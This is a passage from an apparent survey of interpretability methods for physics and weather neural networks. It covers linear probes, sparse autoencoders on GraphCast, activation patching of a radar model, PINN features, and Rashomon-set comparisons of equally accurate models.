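Vafa and colleagues give several reasons for testing this way. A network's internal workings are hard to understand and may not reflect its behaviour on new data. Several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a probe cannot show which one the network uses. Testing only the original predictions cannot distinguish between networks that reach the same predictions in different ways. The main reason is that people use foundation models, which are large networks trained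 for general use, as a starting point for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a data set and returns a function. If such a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, its inductive bias should favour functions of the Newtonian state.

This is a good argument for using the probe to test whether knowledge carries over to new tasks. But it is more a concession to the objection than an answer, since the probe is meant to measure what the network learns next. The Othello results also suggest that the probe can miss something. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on it, no worse than the 0.70 and 0.62 of a trained one with the same design. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both to decide which player had more pieces, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Training on moves had evidently taught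 the network something useful about the board. However, across five types of trained network, better probe results went with better performance on tasks of this kind.

A more direct test of the orbit network would leave its weights alone and calculate the acceleration from three successive predicted positions:

a ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt².

The bins are too coarse for this. If the Earth repeated its last weekly step, it would miss its true position by about 0.0145 AU, the width of one bin. For Jupiter, the error would be about 4% of a bin. Two or three positions therefore can't reveal the force on most planets, and even a perfect network would have to combine many positions to detect it.

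### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) looked for the cause of the failure in how the network handles positions. The transformer turns each bin into a list of 768 numbers. These lists are random at the start of training, so they contain no information about which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues took the trained network published by Vafa's group and used a linear formula to estimate each bin's coordinate from its list. The R² was about 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly from −50 to 50 AU, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the sun to Saturn.

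Liu and colleagues argue that a network without accurate positions cannot work out distances, let alone forces. But the network may store the positions in a way that a linear formula misses, and its accurate predictions suggest that it recovers them somehow. Even so, experiments with simpler data, simulated sine waves, support the idea that the bins are a problem. The error in the recovered coordinates grew with the number of bins and fell with the amount of data, and doubling the number of bins required a little more than twice as much data.

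Vafa's group had also tried giving the network the coordinates as continuous numbers instead of bins, but this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors in the predicted positions, which built up when the network used those positions as its next inputs. The planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to cope with such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, and for every size of training set, networks that used continuous coordinates predicted orbits better than those that used bins.

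They trained these networks on a planet that orbits a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions each network could use. Two are enough in principle. For a short time step, Newton's law gives

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where the last term comes from the sun's pull. A network that receives only two positions has little choice but to compute something like this term. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it.

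To see which method the networks used, Liu and colleagues tried to read two sets of quantities from the internal activations with linear probes. One set described the force, and the other described the ellipse, including the lengths of its axes and its orientation.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
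| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

The network that fits Kepler's ellipses predicts better because it averages out noise over many positions, while the network that uses Newton's force depends entirely on the last two. A researcher who selected the more accurate network would therefore choose the one that fits ellipses.

These results show what a linear probe can read from the networks, but not that the predictions depend on it. The remedy also requires some knowledge of the physics. Liu and colleagues limited the input to two positions because Newton's law is a second-order differential equation, and in an unfamiliar system nobody would know the right number. In a separate post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu (2026) describes strict limits on past inputs as undesirable for tasks such as generating video, which need long-term consistency. He suggests encouraging only some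 parts of a transformer to work locally.

Liu and colleagues did not base their conclusion on fine-tuning, so their result does not show that a network with an accurate internal force would pass Vafa's test. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained a transformer about the same size as Vafa's, with the same 7,000 bins, on 100,000 orbits. They also trained versions with extra physical structure and fine-tuned each of them on 25 force values per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted force by the cosine of the angle between it and the true force, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular.

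The plain transformer had an average cosine of 0.34, so it failed much as Vafa's had. The best version used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own internal description of a planet would change from one moment to the next. It averaged 0.54 and kept an advantage when the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training. But a cosine of 0.54 still corresponds to an error of 57 degrees, and the researchers trained each version only once.

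Christou and colleagues also found that a more accurate model can be less physically consistent. In ordinary orbit prediction, the planet's angular momentum drifted more in the version with the smallest position error (0.063 AU²) than in a version with three times that error. Angular momentum is constant in a real orbit of this kind, so choosing by position error would again favour the less physical model.

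### When a third body matters

A planet follows an exact ellipse only if a single body attracts it with a force that falls with the square of the distance. If a third body of mass m is at position s, the planet's acceleration becomes

d²r/dt² = −GM r/|r|³ + Gm (s − r)/|s − r|³.

The second term changes the size, shape and direction of the ellipse as the planet moves. Jupiter's pull on Saturn is about half a percent of the sun's when the two planets are closest. An ellipse fitted to Saturn's recent positions would therefore predict its motion well at first, then slowly become less accurate. If the third body were another star, the orbit might not resemble an ellipse. The ellipse-fitting network is thus a partially correct solution, valid only when one body's gravity dominates the planet's motion.

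The force-computing network would also be wrong at first, because its inputs do not include the third body. But the sun's part of the force would still be right, and researchers could in principle add the third body's pull as another term, which they could not do with an ellipse-fitting rule.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. The other transformer experiments don't answer the question either, because Vafa's group left out the pull between planets, and Christou and colleagues combined independent orbits in their tests with several planets. Adding a planet disrupted the predictions even though the planets did not pull on one another. The network that Lemos's group used did learn from bodies that all attract one another, but it had Newton's laws of motion built in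 and could not fit ellipses instead.

*Benchmarking Machine Learning for Chaotic Three-Body Dynamics in Astrophysics* (2026) tests learned models on three-body motion more generally. One could compare the ellipse and force solutions by adding a massive neighbour to the simulation and measuring how quickly the predictions of the short-memory and long-memory networks diverge from the true orbit.

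## Examining and altering the model's internal components

Researchers could use linear probes to read a force from one orbit network and an ellipse from another, but not to determine whether the predictions depended on either. A researcher who looks inside a network can make three increasingly strong claims: that a physical quantity can be read from the activations, that the network uses the quantity to make its predictions, and that it uses the quantity correctly throughout the law's domain of validity.

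In the pendulum example, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a network's last hidden layer contains two numbers, h₁ = θ and h₂ = sin θ, and the network predicts a restoring force of ah₁ + bh₂.

| a | b | sin θ can be read from the layer | Altering h₂ changes the force | Error at 10° | Error at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No | 0.5% | 57% |
| ½ | ½ | Yes | Yes | 0.3% | 29% |
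| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

All three networks contain the correct quantity, so finding it does not show which network is right. Altering h₂ shows that the first network ignores it. The second network uses sin θ, and only a test at large angles shows that it also uses θ.

### Reading a quantity from the activations

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations h each time, and fits the formula

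q ≈ w·h + c,

where q is the true value of the physical quantity. The probe's R² on new inputs measures how well it works. Researchers usually keep probes linear because a more flexible one could calculate the quantity for itself. Even a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing, since a wide layer of random units preserves most of the information in its inputs. A good result therefore means more if the same probe does badly on an untrained network.

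A probe can find only a quantity that the researcher has thought of. Examining units one by one does not solve this problem, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder looks for better building blocks by rewriting the activations as

h ≈ b + Σ zₖdₖ.

Each dₖ, called a feature, is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and zₖ is its strength for the current input. The dictionary has more features than h has numbers, but only a few are active at once. Patil and colleagues encouraged this with a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, while MacMillan and Ouellette kept the 32 strongest features and set the rest to zero. Training uses no physics, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. A good match supports only the first claim.

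MacMillan and Ouellette applied the method to GraphCast, which describes the atmosphere internally with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on the globe. They took these numbers from the eighth of 16 processing layers and trained a dictionary of 4,096 features. To find one for tropical cyclones, they compared every feature with maps on which people had marked the storms. They scored the match by F1, which combines the share of flagged points that really belong to a cyclone (the precision P) with the share of cyclone points that the feature flags (the recall R):

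F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Only about one point in 10,000 belonged to a cyclone, so flagging every point would give an F1 of 0.0002. The best feature scored 0.48 and the best single unit 0.01. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, a single unit scored 0.30, nearly as good as the features. No feature matched blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure system obstructs the usual movement of weather.

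MacMillan and Ouellette also trained a sparse autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features also varied with the time of day and the season, because the weather data do, so these cycles are not evidence that a model has learned anything. Judged by eye, the trained model's strongest features looked much more like weather patterns, while most of the untrained model's strongest features marked fixed regions of the globe.

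Two features in the trained GraphCast model followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of the model. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from the weather, but note that they have shown only a correlation. Many things in the polar regions follow the same yearly cycle as the ice. A stricter test would compare the same season across years, including years with unusually high or low ice extent.

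Simpler methods can also find promising directions. Tempest and colleagues used principal component analysis to find a combination of GraphCast's internal numbers that resembled a map of humidity, although they describe their case studies as preliminary.

### Features that change with the random seed

A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, and its features depend on its starting weights. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained five autoencoders on each of GraphCast's 16 layers and compared their features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. In layer 8, every run produced a feature that tracked cyclone positions, but the best F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. The best feature scored far higher than the second best in one run but almost the same in another.

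Liu and colleagues argue that the overall organisation is more stable than the features. In every run, several features tracked a cyclone's position, and some of these also matched the shape of its pressure field. To measure how evenly the four leading features shared a relation, they calculated an effective number,

N = 1 / Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is feature k's share. N is 1 if a single feature has the whole relation and 4 if all four share it equally. For position, N ranged from 3.1 to 3.9 across the five runs, which is fairly consistent. For the pressure field it ranged from 1.2 to 2.9, more than half of the possible range, so "recurs" seems a generous description. Some overlap between position and pressure is also inevitable, because the pressure is lowest at the centre of the storm.

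The match between a feature and a cyclone can also be partially correct. In the run that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, the leading feature responded only weakly to Hurricane Dorian while the storm was forming. It matched the mature hurricane well, with an F1 of 0.85 at one point, but weakened before the storm did. A forecaster who relied on this feature would miss the storm's early and late stages.

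Patil and colleagues found even less agreement between features in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). They trained 18 PINNs, three for each of six equations, and three sparse autoencoders on the last hidden layer of each PINN. They paired features from different runs to match as closely as possible and measured the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine averaged 0.35, and only 1% to 2% of the pairs exceeded 0.7.

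The strongest match between a feature and a physical quantity, a correlation of 0.951, came from a PINN whose solution was 95% wrong. The PINN was meant to solve the convection equation with a wave speed of 30, so the true solution depends only on x − 30t. One feature closely followed this combination. Patil and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the equation's basic invariant even though it could not solve the equation.

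A much simpler explanation is that the feature follows time, one of the network's two inputs. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, nearly all the variation in x − 30t comes from t, and the correlation between the two has a magnitude of 0.998. A feature that followed t alone would therefore match the supposed invariant almost perfectly. The version with speed 1 has a similar problem, since x alone has a correlation of 0.89 with x − t, higher than the best feature's 0.87.

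Patil and colleagues checked their correlations against chance by shuffling the values of each physical quantity over the grid. But shuffling turns a smooth map into noise, which correlates with almost nothing, so two unrelated smooth maps can easily pass this test. Features from an untrained PINN would have made a better comparison, as features from an untrained model did for GraphCast.

### Strengthening a feature

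A researcher can test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature's strength while the network runs. MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied the strength of the cyclone feature by 1 + γ at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida (2021). A sparse autoencoder does not reproduce the activations exactly, so they added the reconstruction error back to ensure that only the cyclone feature changed.

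Positive values of γ strengthened the predicted hurricane, and negative values weakened it. With the feature changed by 5% or 10%, or reduced by 50%, the storm roughly kept its path and died out over land. Increasing the feature by 50% made the storm grow out of control and become unphysical.

MacMillan and Ouellette then checked the altered forecasts against physical laws. Air should not accumulate anywhere without a matching vertical flow, and the pressure at each height should support the weight of the air above. Around a hurricane, the inward push of the pressure should also balance the outward effect of the rotating wind:

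g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv,

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the eye, v the wind speed around it and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. For moderate changes, the wind speeds calculated from the altered pressure field closely matched the predicted ones.

This is good evidence that the feature affects the forecast, but weaker evidence that it represents a hurricane, because the eight later layers also shape the result. Those layers learned from weather in which wind and pressure nearly always balance, and MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they may restore the balance after many kinds of disturbance. The test also does not rule out their worry that the feature only detects rotation, since strengthening the rotation would probably strengthen the hurricane too.

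*Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) studied a smaller weather model, SONNY, with a modified sparse autoencoder in which each feature has its own adjustable response curve. One feature was most active over western Europe during the heatwave of June 2019. Adding increasing amounts of this feature to the activations steadily raised the forecast temperature, by up to 1.4 °C on average over Europe and more than 3 °C in parts of France and Spain. The effect was small elsewhere.

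The forecast surface pressure fell at the same time, which Cheon attributes to the low pressure that can form over hot ground. But the high-pressure systems behind European heatwaves usually raise surface pressure, so a rise would have been just as easy to explain. Cheon reports no comparison with an untrained network or repeat runs with other seeds. The paper's summary also says that such experiments confirmed a typhoon feature, but the experiments described in the paper alter only the heatwave feature.

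Patil and colleagues removed features from their PINNs and measured where the solution changed. They found that the changes were more concentrated than when they removed principal components. However, in their networks the output is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so removing feature k changes it by

Δu = zₖ (W·dₖ),

where W contains the output weights. The second factor is the same everywhere. The solution therefore changes exactly in proportion to the feature's strength at each point, and the map of the changes contains nothing that a map of the feature did not. Sparse features are active in fewer places than principal components, so their effects are bound to be more concentrated.

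A fairer comparison used control features from the same dictionary that were about equally active but did not match the quantity in question. Patil and colleagues subtracted the area affected by these controls from the area affected by the matched feature, so a negative result would favour the matched feature. The result was positive for four of the six equations, but the paper presents these positive values as an advantage, which contradicts its own definition.

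### Patching a radar model

Activation patching takes the new activations from a real run of the network on another input, which avoids having to choose how much to strengthen a feature. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, combined it with a known physical law. Their network receives the positions of 53 reflective markers on a moving person and predicts what a radar would record. A radar wave that bounces off a moving body changes frequency by

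f = 2v/λ,

where λ is the wavelength and v is the speed towards or away from the radar. This is the Doppler law. The training data came from six recordings of a person walking. They did not include v, so the network had to work it out from the changing positions.

Chen and colleagues altered new recordings of a person walking at random. They multiplied the part of every movement towards or away from the radar by a number α and left the sideways part unchanged. An α of 0.5 halves the speed towards the radar, and an α of −1 turns an approach into a retreat. According to the law, the frequency should also be multiplied by α.

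The network predicts a whole spectrum of frequencies, which Chen and colleagues reduced to its average, weighted by power. They plotted the averages for the altered recordings against those for the originals, and the slope of the best line through zero gave the network's response m(α). The law requires m(α) = α, so the consistency score is

M = 1 − Σ (m(α) − α)² / Σ (α − ᾱ)²,

where ᾱ is the average of the tested values. A perfect response scores 1, and the network scored 0.988. If the tested values were evenly spread from −1.16 to 1.16, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07 in the response. A network that ignored the alteration would have a response of 1 for every α and a score of about −2.2.

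However, the score tests only whether frequency is proportional to speed, not whether the factor is 2/λ, because it compares the network's predictions with its own earlier ones. A network whose frequencies were all 20% too low could still score 1. The factor has to be checked using the ordinary error on unaltered recordings.

To find which components of the network carry the response, Chen and colleagues ran the network on an original recording but replaced some components' activations with those from the altered recording. If the output changes as it would for the full alteration, those components are sufficient. They then replaced the activations of all the other components instead. If the response disappears, the chosen components are necessary.

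The network has 18 components that can be patched in this way. Most are attention heads, which combine information from different markers or moments, and the others are feed-forward blocks, which process the result. A search added the most helpful component at each step and removed any that were unnecessary.

| Components in the circuit | Score when only the circuit is patched | Score when everything else is patched |
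|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −2.09 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2.51 |

Patching nine components, half of the total, recovers 91% of the original score. Patching the other half does no better than ignoring the alteration. As a control, Chen and colleagues patched the same nine components with activations from randomly chosen moments, and the score fell to −2.06. The recovery therefore depends on the content of the activations, not only on where they are patched in.

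Probes alone would have given a less accurate account. A linear probe could recover the speed of the markers from the nine components with an R² of 0.77, but also from the other nine with an R² of 0.35, even though the speed information in those other nine hardly influences the response.

Patching also gave some idea of how the network calculates speed. An attention head selects which moments to combine and then passes on information from them, and researchers can patch these two steps separately. In the circuit's heads, patching only the selection of moments gave a score of 0.64, while patching only the information gave −0.32. One important head attends mostly to the earliest moments in each stretch of recording, and another to the latest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network compares distances at different moments and uses longer gaps for slower movements. No single head contained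 much information about speed (the highest R² was 0.21), which fits this explanation because calculating a difference requires distances from two moments.

### Where the Doppler law should hold

A physical law also implies that some changes should have no effect. Movement at right angles to the radar beam causes practically no Doppler shift, so Chen and colleagues removed all movement towards or away from the radar and varied the sideways movement. The predicted frequency hardly changed, which is consistent with the law.

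The nine components outside the circuit also passed this test, but they barely respond to movement towards the radar either, and any component that ignores its input would pass. A test for something that should have no effect is therefore useful only alongside a test for something that should have one. Testing with a person standing still was more demanding, because the shift must be exactly zero. The whole network met this requirement, the nine-component circuit was slightly off, and the remaining components were clearly wrong.

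The radar can measure speeds up to 2.6 metres per second, and the highest speed in the training data, averaged over the body, was 2.24. Chen and colleagues therefore took 2.6/2.24, or about 1.16, as the largest multiple of the recorded speeds at which the law could be tested. Up to this limit, the whole network followed the law closely in both directions. The circuit did so mainly for multiples between 0 and 1 and was less accurate when the direction was reversed. Components outside the circuit may help handle the change of sign.

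Chen and colleagues then tested multiples up to 2 and found that both the network and the circuit departed from the law beyond 1.16. They caution against reading this as a single kind of failure. The speeds are outside the training data, and they are also too high for the radar to measure, so the network has no correct radar reading to imitate. Either fact, or both together, could explain the departure.

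The evidence supports the third claim, but in a narrow range of cases. The only speeds that are both new to the network and measurable by the radar are between 2.24 and 2.6 metres per second. Every alteration also changed the speed of all body parts by the same factor, so Chen and colleagues did not test, for example, arms that swing faster while the legs do not. They also studied only one simple law in one fairly small network.

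### Looking for viscosity in a fluid model

Patkhedkar and colleagues tried to follow seven physical quantities through the layers of a PINN for Burgers' equation,

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²,

which describes a simple fluid with velocity u and viscosity ν. The second term steepens the flow into a sharp front, and viscosity smooths it out. They increased all the weights of one hidden layer by a small random percentage, measured how much each quantity changed, and assigned the quantity to the layer with the largest effect. They repeated this 100 times over the period covered by the training, from t = 0 to t = 1.

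| Quantity | Most frequent layer, t = 0 to 1 | Most frequent layer, t = 0.5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity ν | 5 (69 of 100) | 5 (67) |
| Velocity u | 5 (35) | 5 (33) |
| ∂u/∂t | 6 (34) | 5 (23) |
| ∂u/∂x | 6 (23) | 1 (22) |
| ∂²u/∂x² | 6 (31) | 0 (26) |
| u ∂u/∂x | 6 (34) | 5 (26) |
| ν ∂²u/∂x² | 6 (31) | 0 (26) |

Only two of the seven assignments stayed the same when Patkhedkar and colleagues looked at a shorter period, even though that period lay entirely inside the training range. Viscosity was by far the most consistent, but changing its layer usually moved the solution in the opposite direction from what was expected. They conclude that a strong response does not prove a physically valid connection.

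That conclusion is sound, but the experiment reveals little about physical errors in the network. Apart from viscosity, no quantity had the same winning layer in more than 35 of the 100 repetitions, and with seven layers, chance alone would give each layer about 14 wins. Many of the reported moves from one layer to another may therefore be switches between layers that were nearly tied. All 100 repetitions also used the same trained network, so they do not show whether another training run would give the same assignments. Only six of the seven quantities are distinct, because ν is constant here and multiplying ∂²u/∂x² by a constant does not affect its percentage change. The rows for ∂²u/∂x² and ν∂²u/∂x² are therefore identical.

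The wrong direction may also have a harmless explanation. The network learned the solution for a single viscosity, and its only inputs are position and time, so no layer had to represent viscosity. Larger weights tend to make a network's output steeper, whereas a higher viscosity makes the front smoother, so increasing the weights of almost any layer might resemble lowering the viscosity. To test the direction properly, one could train a network on many viscosities, with ν as an input, and patch activations from a run at one viscosity into a run at another.

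### Physical errors or familiar features

Most of this work found quantities that physicists already expected. The clearest candidate for an error is a set of features in GraphCast that MacMillan and Ouellette call grid-locked. These features are active at particular points of the model's internal grid, often regardless of the weather there. The real atmosphere has no such grid, so a forecast that depended on them would be unphysical. But some grid points have long-distance connections that others lack, so GraphCast may need different internal descriptions at different points to produce the same weather. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether the features harm the forecasts. Switching the features off and checking the forecast errors for a grid pattern would help settle this.

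Patkhedkar and colleagues found an unphysical solution in a second PINN, which they trained to model a mass on a spring with friction. Real oscillations die away towards the resting position, but the network predicted that after the training period the mass would stop far from that position, with the spring still pulling on it. This error was obvious from the predicted path, without examining the network's layers.

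Researchers can easily miss errors when they identify features, because they compare each feature with a list of familiar quantities and count a close match as a success. For example, the pendulum model gains energy because of an extra term εω. A network with this fault would probably contain a feature for the speed ω, which a researcher would label "speed" and count as physics the network had learned. To find the fault, the researcher would have to patch in the speed from another swing at the same angle and check whether the predicted acceleration changes. It should stay the same.

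The sideways-motion test on the radar model is of this kind, and it could have revealed an error because the law determines the correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe their work on forbidden effects as only a beginning, and they tested for these effects by altering the input. No weather study here used a comparable test on a feature. MacMillan and Ouellette's conservation checks come closest, but they test whether the altered forecast is physical, not whether the feature should have influenced it.

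### Several explanations for one network

Even a successful experiment may fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained small networks on logical functions, where they could list and test every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from algorithms instead of circuits, they found that several algorithms could match the same network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

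A network with four hidden units shows how this happens. Its task is to answer yes if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1 and the other is 0. The units are

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₃ = ReLU(a − b), h₄ = ReLU(b − a),

and the network answers yes if ½h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄ is greater than ¼.

| a, b | From h₁ and h₂ | From h₃ and h₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
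| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 0, 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of units gives the right answer without the other. The first pair checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. The second checks whether a exceeds b or b exceeds a. Of the 15 possible selections of units, six give the right answer for all four inputs, and these two pairs are the smallest. The first pair has a second interpretation, since h₁ could equally be counting the inputs that are 1.

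Other sets of components may work as well as the radar circuit. The search added components one at a time and never compared all possible sets of nine. Chen and colleagues also noticed that a head added at the last stage attends to early moments, much like one of the first heads chosen. They suggest that the two may be partly interchangeable.

Méloux and colleagues answer their own objection pragmatically, suggesting that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Anyone who thinks understanding requires a single explanation would need stricter criteria. For their weather features, Liu and colleagues instead describe only what recurs across runs. They also cite evidence that features from different seeds can together span the same set of directions, even when the individual features differ.

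Continuous inputs can also help distinguish rival circuits. If a and b can take values between 0 and 1, the two pairs of units can give different answers. At a = b = ½, the first pair gives ½ (yes) and the second gives 0 (no). The whole network gives ½. Physical quantities such as speed are continuous, so researchers can often test rival circuits in states between or beyond the recorded ones, as Chen and colleagues did with multiples of the recorded speeds.

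Knowing which explanation is right is very important for repairing the model, but less so for detecting an unphysical solution. If someone deleted h₁ and h₂ to remove a faulty rule, the network would still give the same answers to all four inputs. Detection depends less on the explanation because if the predicted radar frequency changed with sideways movement, the model would be wrong whichever components carried the effect.

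## Comparing equally accurate models and choosing among them

A correct explanation of one model describes only that model. Suppose an engineer trains a linear model on the records of the two joining pipes, starting from weights of zero, and gets weights of 0.6 and 1.2. A sound interpretation method will show that each extra litre in the first pipe adds 0.6 litres to the model's predicted outflow, although in the real pipes it adds one litre. Another model that fits the records equally well would have given a different number. To find out how much the records determine about the pipes, the engineer has to examine the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose error is close to the lowest.

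### The range of a variable's importance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a model relies on a variable by scrambling it. Each example receives the variable's value from another example chosen at random, and everything else stays as it was. The model's reliance is the ratio

MR(f) = loss with the variable scrambled / ordinary loss.

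A value of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest value in the Rashomon set R(ε):

MCR = [min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all f in R(ε).

For the pipes, the weights that fit lie on an infinite line, so reliance has no upper limit unless the weights are restricted. Suppose the sum of their squares may not exceed 5. Then w₁ can lie anywhere from −1 to 2.2, so the records don't determine even its sign. Reliance is a ratio to the ordinary loss, which must therefore be above zero, so suppose the outflow meter has noise of typical size 0.1 litres per second. If the first flow typically varies by 0.5 litres per second, the reliance is 1 + 50w₁² for the first pipe and 1 + 200w₂² for the second.

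| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Reliance on the first pipe | Reliance on the second pipe |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 51 | 801 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1 | 451 |
| (0.6, 1.2) | 19 | 289 |
| (1, 1), the correct law | 51 | 201 |
| (2.2, 0.4) | 243 | 33 |

The range for the first pipe is 1 to 243, so a model can ignore that pipe or depend on it heavily and fit equally well. The range for the second pipe is 33 to 801. Every permitted model uses the second pipe, but only because of the limit on the weights. The model (3, 0) ignores the second pipe and fits the records perfectly, but the limit excludes it because the squares of its weights add up to 9.

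Reliance has no sign, so it does not show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. The correct law and the law (−1, 2) both have a reliance of 51 on the first pipe, although (−1, 2) implies that adding water there reduces the outflow. Someone looking for unphysical solutions should therefore compute the range of a signed quantity. Fisher and colleagues' theory also covers such quantities, including the predictions that good models give for a chosen set of inputs. For the pipes at (1, 0), these predictions range from −1 to 2.2 litres per second.

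Scrambling has the same problem as Shapley values with independent inputs, since it creates combinations of flows that no record contains. Fisher and colleagues describe a conditional version that measures only the information a variable adds to the others. In the pipe records, the second flow determines the first, so the conditional reliance on the first pipe is 1 for every model and the check cannot distinguish the models.

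A range of importance calculated from a class of models applies to a physical system only if at least one good model in the class depends on the variable as much as the system does. Fisher and colleagues needed the same assumption when they studied COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they fitted a flexible class of models to its published scores and calculated the range of reliance on race and sex. Their conclusion that race, sex and their possible substitutes were probably not the dominant factors holds only if at least one good model in the class relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

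### Finding the good networks

Fisher and colleagues showed how to compute the range for linear models and for kernel models, a flexible kind of curve fitting. They called computing it for neural networks an open problem, because even finding the single best network is unsolved. Researchers therefore use a sample of networks, and the full range is at least as wide as the range they find in the sample.

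*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) lists three ways to sample equally accurate models. Researchers can retrain the network many times, search for weight changes that alter predictions without raising the loss much, or apply dropout to one trained network, switching off random units while it makes predictions. Dropout takes far less computation than the other two methods, but its samples are all variants of one network, so they probably miss good networks that work very differently.

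The source of randomness in training affects how many networks fall within a given tolerance of the best accuracy. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), changing the starting weights often spread the accuracies more widely than changing the order of the data or the dropout pattern, so fewer networks qualified. On easy tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, every network in the pool qualified even at a small tolerance.

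Many models can qualify without differing much. With a tolerance of 5%, *Rashomon in the Streets* kept all 100 of its decision-tree models and only 32 of its 116 neural networks, but these counts do not show which group's predictions varied more. A million pipe models trained from weights of zero would all qualify but be identical. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) warns that a Rashomon set need not contain diverse predictions, although it often does when there are many input variables. Averaging the whole set can also waste the diversity it has.

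### Disagreement as a warning

Once researchers have several good models, they can compare the models' predictions in a new state. Heljakka and colleagues measure disagreement by taking the standard deviation of the predictions for each input and averaging it over the inputs. A large value means the models cannot all be right, but a small value is harder to interpret.

Comparing two models does not reveal the mistakes they share. Among the image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues, each copy of ResNet-50 mislabeled about 24.1% of the standard photographs, and two copies disagreed on 16%. At least one copy is wrong wherever they disagree, and both may be. Because their error rates are about equal, each copy was wrong on between half and all of these photographs, or 8% to 16% of the full set. On another 8% to 16% of the set, both copies gave the same wrong label. Comparing the copies would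 therefore have missed between a third and two thirds of each copy's mistakes.

The pipes show why agreement can be misleading. When gradient descent starts from the weights (a, b), it ends at

w₁ = 0.6 + 0.8a − 0.4b.

If the starting weights are random with a typical size of 0.1, about 95% of the trained models have w₁ between 0.42 and 0.78. Their predictions at (1, 0) nearly agree, but nearly all are wrong because the correct value is 1. If the typical size is 1, the 95% range is −1.2 to 2.4, which includes the correct value. The records are the same in both cases, and the amount of disagreement depends entirely on the starting weights, so an engineer could not use it as an error bar.

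Training settings also affect how much real networks disagree. On three collections of small images, Heljakka and colleagues found that networks trained with larger batches (more examples per weight update) or smaller steps tended to disagree less. These networks were also more alike internally. Heljakka and colleagues regard internal differences as a hidden risk and want researchers to expose them as fully as possible, even when the predictions agree.

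Training several architectures is a better precaution than retraining one with different random seeds, but different architectures can also share an error. The six that Lin, Hu and colleagues used shared an error involving water vapour.

### Features that recur across data samples

The models in these comparisons shared training data. Another approach is to split the data in two, fit a model to each part and keep only the structure that appears in both models. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, tested this approach on models of brain activity, using simulated data with a known answer.

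Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. In Genkin and Engel's models, the rate of spikes depends on a hidden state x, which moves like a ball in a landscape while random kicks push it around:

dx/dt = −DΦ′(x) + √(2D) ξ(t).

Here Φ(x) is the height of the landscape, ξ(t) is random noise and D sets the noise strength. A valley in Φ is an attractor, so the number of valleys is a claim about how the neurons behave. The landscape can take any shape and is easy to read from a plot, so we can check whether a model that predicts well also has the right structure.

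Genkin and Engel started from a simple landscape and adjusted it by gradient descent for up to 100,000 steps to make the recorded spikes more probable. At some point the fitted landscape closely matched the true one, but further training added false features to the correct shape, mostly by fitting chance patterns in those spikes. The score on held-out spikes hardly changed during this stage, so many different landscapes predicted new data almost equally well. Spikes generated by the overfitted models also had nearly the same averages and correlations as the real ones.

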